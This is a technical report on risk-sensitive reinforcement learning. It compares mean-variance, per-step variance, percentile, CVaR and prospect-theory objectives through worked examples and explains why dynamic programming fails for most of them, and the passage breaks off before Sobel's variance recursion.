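# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with mean-variance, percentile and prospect-theoretic objectives: methods and their limits

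## Background: how an agent learns to maximise average reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each decision, according to rules the system's designer sets in advance. Because the same behaviour can bring different rewards on different occasions, the standard goal is to maximise the total reward averaged over everything that might happen.

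Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces that average with another feature of the total, such as its variance, a percentile, the average of the worst outcomes, or a score from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people value gambles. Most methods for these objectives modify the ordinary ones, and they usually fail where the ordinary method relied on a special property of averages.

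### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking $a$ in $s$, a horizon $H$ (the number of decisions, possibly infinite) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the reward is random, $R(s,a)$ is its mean. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the "Markov" assumption as the current state and action containing everything that helps to predict the next state and reward. Whether this holds depends mostly on how well the modeller has chosen the states.

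This section uses one small example throughout. A workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn each morning. The operator can run a good machine slowly, which earns 2 and leaves it good, or fast, which earns 4 but leaves it worn with probability one half. A worn machine spends the day in repair, earns nothing, and is good again the next morning. The job lasts three days, the machine starts out good, and its condition afterwards does not matter.

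One run of the job from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward it brings is the return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H .$$

With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), an operator who runs the machine fast, loses a day to repair and then runs it fast again gets a return of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The return is random, and the rest of this report is about which feature of its distribution to optimise.

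Discounting keeps the return finite when the horizon is infinite, and it favours early rewards over late ones. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets a discount of $\gamma$ as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends at each step. This interpretation preserves the average return but generally not other properties of its distribution. For example, with a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return is always exactly 10. If the episode stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the undiscounted total still averages 10, but its standard deviation is about 9.5.

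### Policies and what they may depend on

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each situation, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities to several. Policies also differ in how much of the past they use, which matters a great deal in risk-sensitive problems.

A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time step. An example is "run slowly on the first two days and fast on the last, whenever the machine is good". A reward-tracking policy also depends on the reward collected so far. On the second morning, a good machine may have earned 2 (it ran slowly) or 4 (it ran fast and survived), and a reward-tracking policy can choose a different speed in each case, which a Markov policy cannot. A history-dependent policy may use every past state and action. By the third morning, a good machine may have earned 4 either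 by running slowly twice or by running fast, wearing out and being repaired, and only a history-dependent policy can treat these two histories differently.

Each class contains the one before it, and the classes grow quickly. Counting only deterministic policies, even this toy problem has 8 Markov, 64 reward-tracking and 256 history-dependent ones.

### The Bellman equation

For the average return, none of the extra policies are needed, and the reason is a recursion named after Richard Bellman. Write $V^\pi_k(s)$ for the expected return when the machine is in state $s$, $k$ days remain, and the agent follows a Markov policy $\pi$. Split the return into today's reward and the return from tomorrow onwards, $G = r + \gamma G'$. Then

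$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[G' \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G' \mid s'] \,\big|\, s\,\big].$$

The first equality holds because expectations add, even when the two quantities depend on each other. The second holds because the expectation of a conditional expectation is the plain expectation: averaging tomorrow's prospects within each possible next state, and then over next states, gives the same number as averaging once over everything. The Markov assumption allows the inner term to depend on $s'$ alone, so it is simply tomorrow's value. Written out, with $V^\pi_0 = 0$,

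$$V^\pi_k(s) = \sum_a \pi_k(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi_{k-1}(s')\Big].$$

To find the best policy instead of scoring a given one, replace the average over actions by a maximum:

$$V^*_k(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^*_{k-1}(s')\Big].$$

Working backwards from the last day in this way is dynamic programming. For the machine it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

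| Days left | Good, run slowly | Good, run fast | Best value, good | Value, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + ½·4 + ½·0 = 6 | 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 3 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + ½·6 + ½·4 = 9 | 9 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

Running fast on the first day gives the best average, 9. With two days left, the two speeds tie.

The same backward argument shows why some deterministic Markov policy always maximises the average reward in a finite problem. With one day left, the reward already earned adds the same constant to every option, so it cannot change which has the highest mean, and the rest of the history is irrelevant by the Markov assumption. Randomising does not help, because a weighted average of the options' values cannot exceed the largest of them. Some fixed action, depending only on the state, is therefore best on the last day, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier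 day in turn. For an infinite horizon with $\gamma < 1$, the best policy need not depend on the time step. As Murphy notes, each sweep of the maximisation multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the starting guess, so 22 sweeps are enough to cut it tenfold at $\gamma = 0.9$.

### When the model is unknown

All of this assumed that the operator knows the probability of wear. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that the classical theory assumes the transition probabilities are fully specified and the objective is an expected value. In practice, either or both assumptions can fail. They add that computer scientists mostly worked on dropping the first assumption, while control theorists and operations researchers worked on dropping the second, and that work on dropping both came later.

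Throughout the subject, it matters whether the agent knows the model or can only sample from it. An agent that knows the model can compute a policy from it, which the literature often calls planning; otherwise it must estimate from episodes run in a simulator or the real system. Exact dynamic programming takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow very quickly. A workshop with twenty such machines, for example, has over a million joint conditions. Large problems therefore often need approximation and sampling even when the probabilities are known.

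**Temporal-difference learning** estimates values from samples by using the Bellman equation one transition at a time. The agent keeps a current estimate $V(s)$ for each state. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The quantity $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a one-sample version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and the bracket is the gap between it and the present estimate. (In a problem with a fixed horizon, the time step counts as part of the state.)

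Suppose the machine has two days left and is running fast, all the values are already correct, and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the machine survives, the target is 4 + 4 = 8 and the estimate moves from 6 to 6.2. If it wears out, the target is 4 and the estimate moves to 5.8. These changes cancel on average, so the estimate fluctuates around 6. For it to converge, the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Under those conditions, and with a separate table entry for every state that the agent keeps visiting, the estimates converge to the true values. If a neural network replaces the table, they may diverge.

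The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and move $V(s)$ towards the return that followed. This Monte Carlo estimate does not use other value estimates, but it is noisier because each update includes the randomness of the whole episode.

The agent can choose actions by learning a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state-action pair. Q-learning, the best-known version, uses the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is a sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the maximum. When the values are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink as above. The data may come from a policy other than the one being learned, such as an older or deliberately exploratory policy.

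**The policy gradient** does without the Bellman equation. The designer writes the policy as a function $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, for instance the weights of a neural network, and the agent repeatedly nudges $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G]$. The difficulty is to estimate that direction without knowing the transition probabilities. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole episode and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the policy. Multiplying and dividing by $p_\theta(\tau)$ gives

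$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \frac{\nabla p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}\, G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[G\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, then for each step the policy's probability of the action times the environment's probability of the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The unknown transition probabilities drop out:

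$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) \Big].$$

This is the likelihood-ratio formula. An agent can estimate the right-hand side by running episodes, multiplying each return by the summed gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken, and averaging the results. The REINFORCE algorithm computes this estimate and then updates the policy parameters with a step in the direction of the estimated gradient.

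The gradient estimate is noisy, and there are two common ways to reduce the noise. One is to subtract a baseline $b$ from $G$. This leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all episodes sum to 1 and so $\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$ averages to zero. The other is to multiply each action's term only by the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot influence earlier ones. This second method relies on the return being a sum of rewards, and it does not work for an arbitrary function of the return. Actor-critic methods replace the sampled return with a temporal-difference estimate, which reduces the noise further but adds some bias.

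Policy gradient methods require a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and in general they guarantee only a local optimum. But the derivation does not use the fact that $G$ is a sum of rewards, so any other score computed from the finished episode could replace it. Buffet and colleagues make the related point that methods which evaluate whole episodes allow more performance criteria than methods which evaluate single steps.

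### Two policies with the same average

If we shorten the machine's job to two days, running slowly and then fast gives a return of 2 + 4 = 6 every time. Running fast whenever the machine is good gives 8 or 4, with equal probability. Both policies average 6, so a risk-neutral operator, who cares only about the expected return, values them equally.

The learning algorithms cannot distinguish the two speeds either. Temporal-difference learning estimates a value of 6 for both. If the policy runs fast on the first day with probability $\theta$ and the baseline is 6, slow episodes contribute nothing to the gradient estimate, while fast ones contribute $+2/\theta$ and $-2/\theta$ equally often. The true gradient is zero, so $\theta$ drifts only because of sampling noise.

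An operator who owes 5 at the end of the job will prefer the steady policy, because it always covers the debt and the fast one fails half the time. If the debt were 7, the operator would prefer the fast policy, because only that policy ever earns enough. An objective that considers more than the average can therefore favour the riskier policy.

Policies with the same average return can still differ greatly, and the difference can be hard to notice. For example, one policy might always return 100, while another returns 110 in 95% of episodes and loses 90 in the other 5%, which also averages 100. Someone who tries the second policy for twenty episodes has a 36% chance of never seeing a loss, and would then conclude that it is the better policy.

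Rewards can also vary within an episode. Prashanth and Fu compare a stream of zeros with one that alternates forever between 100 and −100. Both streams have a long-run average of zero, and because both are deterministic, the variance of that average is also zero. Distinguishing them requires a measure of how far single-step rewards deviate from their mean.

Someone who runs the job thousands of times, pools the proceeds and can absorb the bad runs still has good reason to maximise the average, because the total over many independent runs will be close to the number of runs times the mean. The case for another objective is strongest when there are few episodes, when a bad one does lasting harm, or when each episode matters to a different person. Prashanth and Fu give the example of traffic control, where the requirement might be that a delay stays under an hour with 99% probability, which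 a low average delay does not guarantee to any particular driver.

The operator could keep the standard learning method and adjust the rewards. Subtracting a small penalty for running fast would break the tie in favour of the steady policy, but the operator can set that penalty only if they already know which behaviour is right. Also, for someone who owes 5, the value of earning another 4 tomorrow depends on how much they earned today, which a reward of the form $R(s,a)$ does not include.

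## Choosing what to optimise: variance, percentile, tail average or prospect value

A designer can score the whole distribution of returns instead of adjusting the rewards, and look for the policy with the best score. The scores below are static objectives, which apply once to the return of the whole episode. Nested objectives apply a risk measure at every step. These static scores often rank policies differently, even on very simple problems.

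In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who finds a betting coupon and can choose a safe or a risky bet. The safe bet pays 20 euros with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing. The risky bet costs an extra 5 euros and, net of that cost, yields 50 with probability 0.51, 0 with probability 0.05 and −5 with probability 0.44. Each bet is a policy for an episode of one step. The means are 19 and 23.3 euros, so a risk-neutral agent takes the risky bet.

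| Score | Safe bet | Risky bet | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19 | 23.3 | risky |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 18.8 | 15.9 | safe |
| 10th percentile | 20 | −5 | safe |
| Median | 20 | 50 | risky |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | −5 | safe |
| CPT value | 11.07 | 9.45 | safe |

### Variance of the return

Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that investors weigh a portfolio's expected return against its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Matthew Sobel brought the variance of the return into discounted Markov decision processes in 1982. The mean-variance objective is

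$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - \mathbb{E}[G]^2 ,$$

where the designer chooses the penalty $\lambda$. The safe bet has variance 0.95·400 − 19² = 19, and the risky one 1286 − 23.3² = 743.1. The risky bet scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches 4.3/724.1, or about 0.006. The threshold is so small because $\lambda$ multiplies squared euros. If someone recorded the same bets in cents, the threshold would be a hundred times smaller, so a penalty tuned on one reward scale does not carry over to another. Exponential utility, an older alternative, behaves like a mean-variance objective when its risk parameter is small.

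The designer can also maximise the mean under a cap on the variance, which may lead to a different policy. With a cap of 400, the agent can take the risky bet at random 52% of the time and average 21.2. No value of $\lambda$ would make that mixture the unique best choice, because mixing two bets with different means adds variance of its own, so one of the pure bets always scores at least as well.

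The main defect of mean-variance objectives is that they penalise good surprises as much as bad ones. Take a free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 9, so with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 1$ it scores 1 − 9 = −8. Refusing the ticket scores 0, so the agent refuses it, although accepting could never leave it worse off. With a smaller penalty, the same problem occurs at larger prizes. A ticket that pays $x$ with probability $p$ scores below zero whenever $x > 1/(\lambda(1-p))$, so at $\lambda = 0.006$ the agent turns down a free 10% chance of winning anything above about 185.

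An agent that can throw away reward may therefore learn to do so. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the risky bet scores −13.9. If the agent threw away 30 of the 50 whenever it won, the score would rise to 0.45.

Other measures of spread avoid some of these problems. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies nine of them, including the standard deviation, the semi-variance (which counts only outcomes below the mean) and the Gini deviation (half the average gap between two independent returns). The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, but an agent that penalises it can still refuse free tickets. Subtracting the Gini deviation from the mean avoids this, because the result equals the expected value of the smaller of two independent returns, which cannot fall when outcomes improve. The free ticket scores 0.1 on this measure.

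### Per-step variance

Jerzy Filar, Lodewijk Kallenberg and Huey-Miin Lee studied a different variance in 1989, the spread of single-step rewards around their average. For an undiscounted episode of $H$ steps it is

$$\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} (r_t - \bar r)^2\Big], \qquad \bar r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{H},$$

and for a process that never ends one takes the limit as $H$ grows.

In the two-day version of the workshop, running slowly and then fast always earns 2 on the first day and 4 on the second. The return therefore has zero variance, but the per-step variance is 1 because the two days' rewards differ. Running fast on both days gives a return variance of 4 and a per-step variance of 3.

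The per-step measure also does not capture how rewards at different steps are correlated. Suppose an agent earns +1 or −1 on each of 100 steps. If one coin toss at the start determines every reward, the return has a standard deviation of 100. If a new coin toss determines each reward, the standard deviation is 10. The per-step variance is 1 in both cases. Over $H$ steps, the variance of the return is at most $H^2$ times the per-step variance, but in the second case this bound is 100 times the actual variance.

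Prashanth and Fu develop algorithms for both per-step variance and the variance of the total return, without deciding which is more appropriate. The choice usually depends on the application. A firm that has to pay wages every week cares about variation from step to step, while someone who settles accounts once at the end cares about variation in the total.

### Percentiles and chance constraints

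A percentile objective, or value-at-risk (VaR), looks at a single point of the distribution. At risk level $\alpha$ it is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \max\{\, g : \Pr(G < g) \le \alpha \,\},$$

the highest target that the return misses with probability at most $\alpha$. Filar, Dmitry Krass and Keith Ross applied percentile criteria to the long-run average reward of Markov decision processes in 1995. Many papers state the definition for costs. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, for example, use a confidence level, so their 95% corresponds to a risk level of 5% here.

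A chance constraint instead fixes the target $b$ and caps the probability of falling short of it. This is equivalent to a lower bound on the percentile, since $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) \ge b$ holds exactly when $\Pr(G < b) \le \alpha$. Designers usually maximise the mean subject to such a cap. Chow and colleagues let the constraint apply to a quantity other than the reward, so an agent can, for example, maximise revenue while limiting the probability of using too much fuel.

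Which of the two bets is better depends on the risk level. The safe bet's percentile is 20 at every level from 5% upwards. The risky bet's is −5 below 44%, 0 from 44% to 49%, and 50 above 49%. The safe bet is therefore better at every level below 49%, and the risky bet is better at the median. With a fixed target, the better bet similarly depends on the target chosen. The safe bet misses a target of 20 only 5% of the time, against 49% for the risky bet, but it always misses a target of 25.

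A percentile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose the safe bet's 5% chance of getting nothing became a 5% chance of losing a million. Its 10th percentile would still be 20, and it would still beat the risky bet by this measure. Training an agent on this objective therefore does not discourage disasters that are rare enough to fall below the chosen percentile, and the agent may learn to make them worse if doing so slightly improves the percentile.

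Chow and colleagues consider VaR most useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. If all failures are about equally bad, their severity hardly matters and only their probability needs to be controlled. In finance, the size of a rare loss also matters, so they recommend examining the tail of the loss distribution.

### Percentiles over an uncertain model

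The term "percentile optimisation" also refers to a different problem, in which the randomness comes from not knowing the model. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the observation that designers estimate rewards and transition probabilities from data, so a policy may perform quite differently from what the estimates suggest. Let $M$ stand for the unknown model, with a probability distribution over what it might be. The goal is to find a policy and the highest level $y$ such that

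$$\Pr_M\big(\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] \ge y\,\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

The inner expectation averages over episodes, so the luck of a single episode drops out, and the percentile covers only the uncertainty about $M$.

Suppose the workshop's operator does not know the probability that fast running wears the machine out, and thinks 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely. Over two days, running fast averages 6.8 if the probability is 0.3 and 5.2 if it is 0.7, so its 10th percentile over models is 5.2. Its 10th percentile over outcomes is 4, because any single job may go badly whichever model is true. Running slowly first gives 6 by both measures. More data about wear would narrow the gap between 6.8 and 5.2 but not change the luck in a single job. Repeating the job many times would average out the luck, but a mistaken belief about wear would still lower the expected return every time.

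Delage and Mannor's main result is that the difficulty depends on the form of the uncertainty. Suppose the transition probabilities are known and the rewards are jointly Gaussian, and let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is the sum of $x(s,a)R(s,a)$, which is Gaussian because it is linear in the rewards. Its $\alpha$-percentile is its mean minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. For $\alpha$ below one half, maximising this percentile is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. With general reward distributions or uncertain transition probabilities, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, describes the problem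 as NP-hard even when the uncertainty is limited to a short list of candidate models, and says that exact mixed-integer methods had solved only small instances.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) takes the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, so it counts the size of the losses that a percentile leaves out. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made it practical to optimise by computing VaR and CVaR together. For rewards, their formula becomes

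$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\nu}\Big\{\, \nu - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\nu - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

We can read $\nu$ as a trial target. The formula subtracts from it the average shortfall, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. Increasing the target raises the formula's value while the probability of missing the target is below $\alpha$ and lowers it once that probability exceeds $\alpha$, so the best $\nu$ is the percentile. For the safe bet with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\nu = 0$ gives 0, $\nu = 20$ gives 20 − 10·(0.05·20) = 10, and $\nu = 30$ gives −80, so the maximum is 10. For the risky bet, the worst 10% of returns are all −5, so the tail average is −5.

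The common description of the tail average as "the average of the returns below VaR" can be inaccurate, as it is for the safe bet. The bet's worst 10% consists of the 5% chance of 0 and another 5% taken from the chance of 20, so its tail average is 10. Its VaR is 20, but averaging the returns strictly below 20 gives 0, and averaging those at or below 20 gives 19. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions in which single values have positive probability, as they do in any finite set of samples.

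As the risk level $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible return, and at 100% it equals the mean. The safe bet has the higher CVaR at every level below about 86%.

CVaR does not depend on outcomes above the tail. If the risky bet's prize were 5,000 instead of 50, its 10% CVaR would still be −5, and an agent that maximised CVaR alone would still take the safe bet. This is a good reason to combine CVaR with the mean, either as a weighted sum or by maximising the mean subject to a lower limit on CVaR.

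### The prospect-theory value

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) began as an account of how people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 people which sure amounts they would accept in place of various gambles and fitted curves to the answers. The theory measures every outcome $x$ as a gain or loss from a reference point, here 0, and passes it through a value function:

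$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \ \text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \ \text{ for } x < 0 .$$

The exponent makes each further euro matter slightly less. The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. A probability weighting function then distorts the probabilities. For gains it is

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\big(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\big)^{1/0.61}},$$

and for losses $w^-$ has the same form with 0.69. All these numbers are medians over the participants. The curve lies above the true probability when $p$ is small and below it when $p$ is moderate or large: $w^+(0.05)$ is about 0.13, while $w^+(0.95)$ is 0.79.

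The word "cumulative" refers to what the curve acts on. Weighting each outcome's probability separately would produce absurdities. Since $w^+(0.1)$ is 0.186, ten equally likely prizes of 9.1, 9.2 and so on up to 10 would carry a total weight of 1.86, and the gamble would be worth more than a sure 10. CPT instead applies the curve to the probability of doing at least this well, and gives each gain the difference between neighbouring values:

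$$\mathrm{CPT}(G) = \sum_{x>0} v(x)\big[w^+(\Pr(G \ge x)) - w^+(\Pr(G > x))\big] + \sum_{x<0} v(x)\big[w^-(\Pr(G \le x)) - w^-(\Pr(G < x))\big].$$

When all outcomes are gains, the weights now add up to 1.

The safe bet is worth 13.96 × 0.793 = 11.07. For the risky bet, the gain contributes 31.27 × 0.426 = 13.31 and the loss −9.27 × 0.417 = −3.86, for a total of 9.45. (Brihaye and colleagues print 10.19, which does not follow from their own formula and parameters. The safe bet wins either way.)

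Brihaye and colleagues say that most people choose the safe bet. Expected utility theory, which averages a function of the outcome using true probabilities, can explain that choice in this example, although they say it cannot. With the value function above and the true probabilities, the safe bet scores higher, by 13.3 to 11.9. With probability weighting alone and euros at face value, the risky bet scores higher, by 19.2 to 15.9.

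Probability weighting matters more when the outcomes are rare. Tversky and Kahneman's participants valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at a median of $14, nearly three times its expected value of $5. They made the risk-seeking choice in 78% of cases when the chance of a gain was 10% or less, and in 10% of cases when it was at least 50%. For losses the pattern reversed, with 20% risk-seeking choices when the loss was unlikely and 87% when it was likely.

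A CPT agent therefore sometimes seeks risk. Given a choice between a sure loss of 100 and a 60% chance of losing 200, it takes the gamble, even though the gamble loses 120 on average.

Changing the reference point alone can reverse the choice. Suppose the person with the coupon needs 30 euros and regards anything less as a loss. The safe bet then scores −20.2 and the risky one −16.9, so the risky bet is preferred. The choice also depends on what counts as one episode. If the person has two coupons and scores the total, one bet of each kind scores highest, at 21.9, against 21.8 for two safe bets and 20.5 for two risky ones. An agent that scored each coupon separately would choose the safe bet both times.

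### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. For a score $S$ where higher is better, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if $G$ is at least as large as $G'$ in every case, then $S(G) \ge S(G')$.
- **Translation:** adding a sure amount $c$ to the return adds $c$ to the score.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
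- **Superadditivity:** $S(G + G') \ge S(G) + S(G')$, so combining two risks never makes the total worse than the sum of its parts. (Papers that measure losses call this subadditivity.)

| Score | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − λ × variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Mean − λ × standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Percentile (VaR) | yes | yes | yes | no |
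| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CPT value | yes | no | no | no |

The free lottery ticket shows why the first two rows fail monotonicity. The variance also breaks homogeneity, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance instead of doubling it. Luo and colleagues point out that measures of spread follow their own axioms. Adding a constant to the return should leave its spread unchanged but must shift a coherent risk measure by that amount, so no function can be both.

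Percentiles are not superadditive, so the percentile of a total can be worse than the sum of the separate percentiles. Suppose two delivery robots each have an independent 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. The 5% percentile of each is 0, so each looks free of risk. But at least one of them causes a loss 7.8% of the time, so the 5% percentile of the total is −100. A fleet can therefore break its percentile limit even when every robot meets its own. The 5% CVaR is −80 for each robot and −103 for the pair, so adding the separate figures overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

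CPT satisfies monotonicity because its weighting is cumulative. It fails the translation axiom because a constant bonus can turn losses into gains. It also fails superadditivity, even for sure gains, because $v(20)$ is less than twice $v(10)$.

These axioms are not equally important when training an agent. Violating monotonicity is the most serious, because an agent that can discard reward will exploit the violation. Superadditivity matters mainly to someone who adds up risks across several agents or divides a risk budget among them. Homogeneity may not be desirable even in principle, because a loss of 200 may be much more than twice as bad as a loss of 100 for someone who has only 150.

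### Should a machine copy human attitudes to risk?

CPT is the only one of these objectives that began as a description of behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether a machine should maximise it. Brihaye and colleagues want it to prescribe decisions as well as predict them. They argue that the option with the largest CPT value is the one a human would prefer, so an algorithm that maximises CPT can apply human preferences to problems too large for people to comprehend. They also stress CPT's axiomatic foundation and the many experiments that support it. Prashanth and Fu call it highly suitable for human decision-making systems. The argument is strongest for a system that acts for someone else, since a person who delegates a choice presumably wants their own attitude to risk respected.

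Tversky and Kahneman, however, offered prospect theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", and it describes some choices that people would probably not defend. If exactly one of ten tickets pays 10, the fitted curves value each ticket at a sure 1.48. An agent that decided on each ticket separately would therefore give up 14.8 in sure gains to hold all ten, which together pay exactly 10. People also choose differently when the same options are presented as gains instead of losses, and Tversky and Kahneman note that no formal theory of this framing exists. The designer of a CPT agent has to pick the reference point without guidance from the theory.

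Tversky and Kahneman found that their fitted curve worked well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but they warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it. Many safety problems involve such small probabilities. The curve treats a loss with a probability of 1 in 10,000 as if it were about 17 in 10,000, and the experiment provides no data to support that figure. The parameters also differ between people and cultures, as Brihaye and colleagues acknowledge, so a system built on the median values may suit few of its users.

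A designer who wants to predict people, for instance to simulate drivers who will share the road with an automated car, needs a descriptive model. The choice is harder when the system acts on a person's behalf, because it depends on whether their choices reveal what they want or only how they misjudge the odds. CPT's value function can capture a real preference, such as a commuter minding being 10 minutes late more than they enjoy being 10 minutes early, and a route planner can respect that. But the weighting curve gives a traffic jam that happens once in a hundred trips about four times the weight its frequency justifies. Keeping the value function and using true probabilities seems the better default, unless the person knows the real frequencies and still wants the weighted choice.

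### What each objective requires

| Objective | Suited to | The designer must specify | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | Returns spread fairly evenly around their mean, with no very large prizes | A penalty in the right units, or a cap on the variance | Whether a deviation is good or bad |
| Per-step variance | Steady income or output over a long run | A penalty or cap, and the average to measure from | How rewards at different steps add up |
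| Percentile or chance constraint | Pass-or-fail targets where all failures are about equally bad | A risk level or a target | How far below the target a failure falls |
| Percentile over models | Policies built from limited data and used many times | A probability distribution over possible models | The luck of a single episode |
| CVaR | Rare losses whose size matters | A risk level, and usually a weight or limit to combine it with the mean | Everything above the tail |
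| CPT value | Predicting people's choices, or acting for someone who endorses its weights | A reference point, a value function and two weighting curves | The true frequency of rare outcomes, which it distorts |

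## Why the usual step-by-step solution breaks, and when it survives

Dynamic programming finds an optimal policy for the average return, but it can produce the wrong policy for most risk-sensitive objectives, because the best action in one state may depend on what would have happened in other states or on how much reward the agent has already collected.

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) identify two properties that an objective must have for working backwards to find the best policy in every undiscounted problem with a fixed horizon. The first, independence, means that if one return distribution scores higher than another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion does not reverse their order. An agent choosing an action can then ignore the states it did not reach. The second, translation, means that adding the same fixed amount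 to both returns does not reverse their order, so the agent can ignore the reward it already has. The mean has both properties.

Percentiles and CVaR violate independence. Suppose that in half of all episodes an agent reaches a state where it can choose between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.88 and nothing otherwise. In the other half, it earns 20 whatever it does.

| Score at risk level 10% | Sure 5 | Gamble |
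|---|---|---|
| Percentile, calculated in that state | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, calculated in that state | 5 | 0 |
| Percentile, calculated from the start | 5 | 20 |
| CVaR, calculated from the start | 5 | 8 |

Dynamic programming compares the two options within the state, where the gamble fails 12% of the time, and picks the guaranteed 5. Over all episodes, the gamble fails only 6% of the time and is the better choice by both measures.

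An expected utility always has independence but usually lacks translation. For example, an agent that maximises the average square root of its return, and has earned nothing so far, prefers a sure 4 to a 50% chance of 10, since 2 is more than 1.58. If it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble, since 10.24 is more than 10.20. The CPT value lacks both properties because it transforms both outcomes and probabilities nonlinearly.

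### Sobel's recursion for the variance

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only when the terms are uncorrelated:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2).$$

In the three-day workshop, suppose the operator runs the machine fast whenever it is good. The variances of the three days' rewards are 0, 4 and 3, which sum to 7. But the return is 12 with probability one quarter and 8 otherwise, so its variance is 3. The difference comes from a covariance of −2 between the second and third days' rewards, since a day spent in repair guarantees a good machine the next morning.

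Sobel's 1982 paper nevertheless gives a Bellman-type equation for the variance. For a fixed policy whose reward depends only on the state, let $V_k(s)$ be the expected return with $k$ steps left and $\sigma^2_k(s)$ its variance. Then

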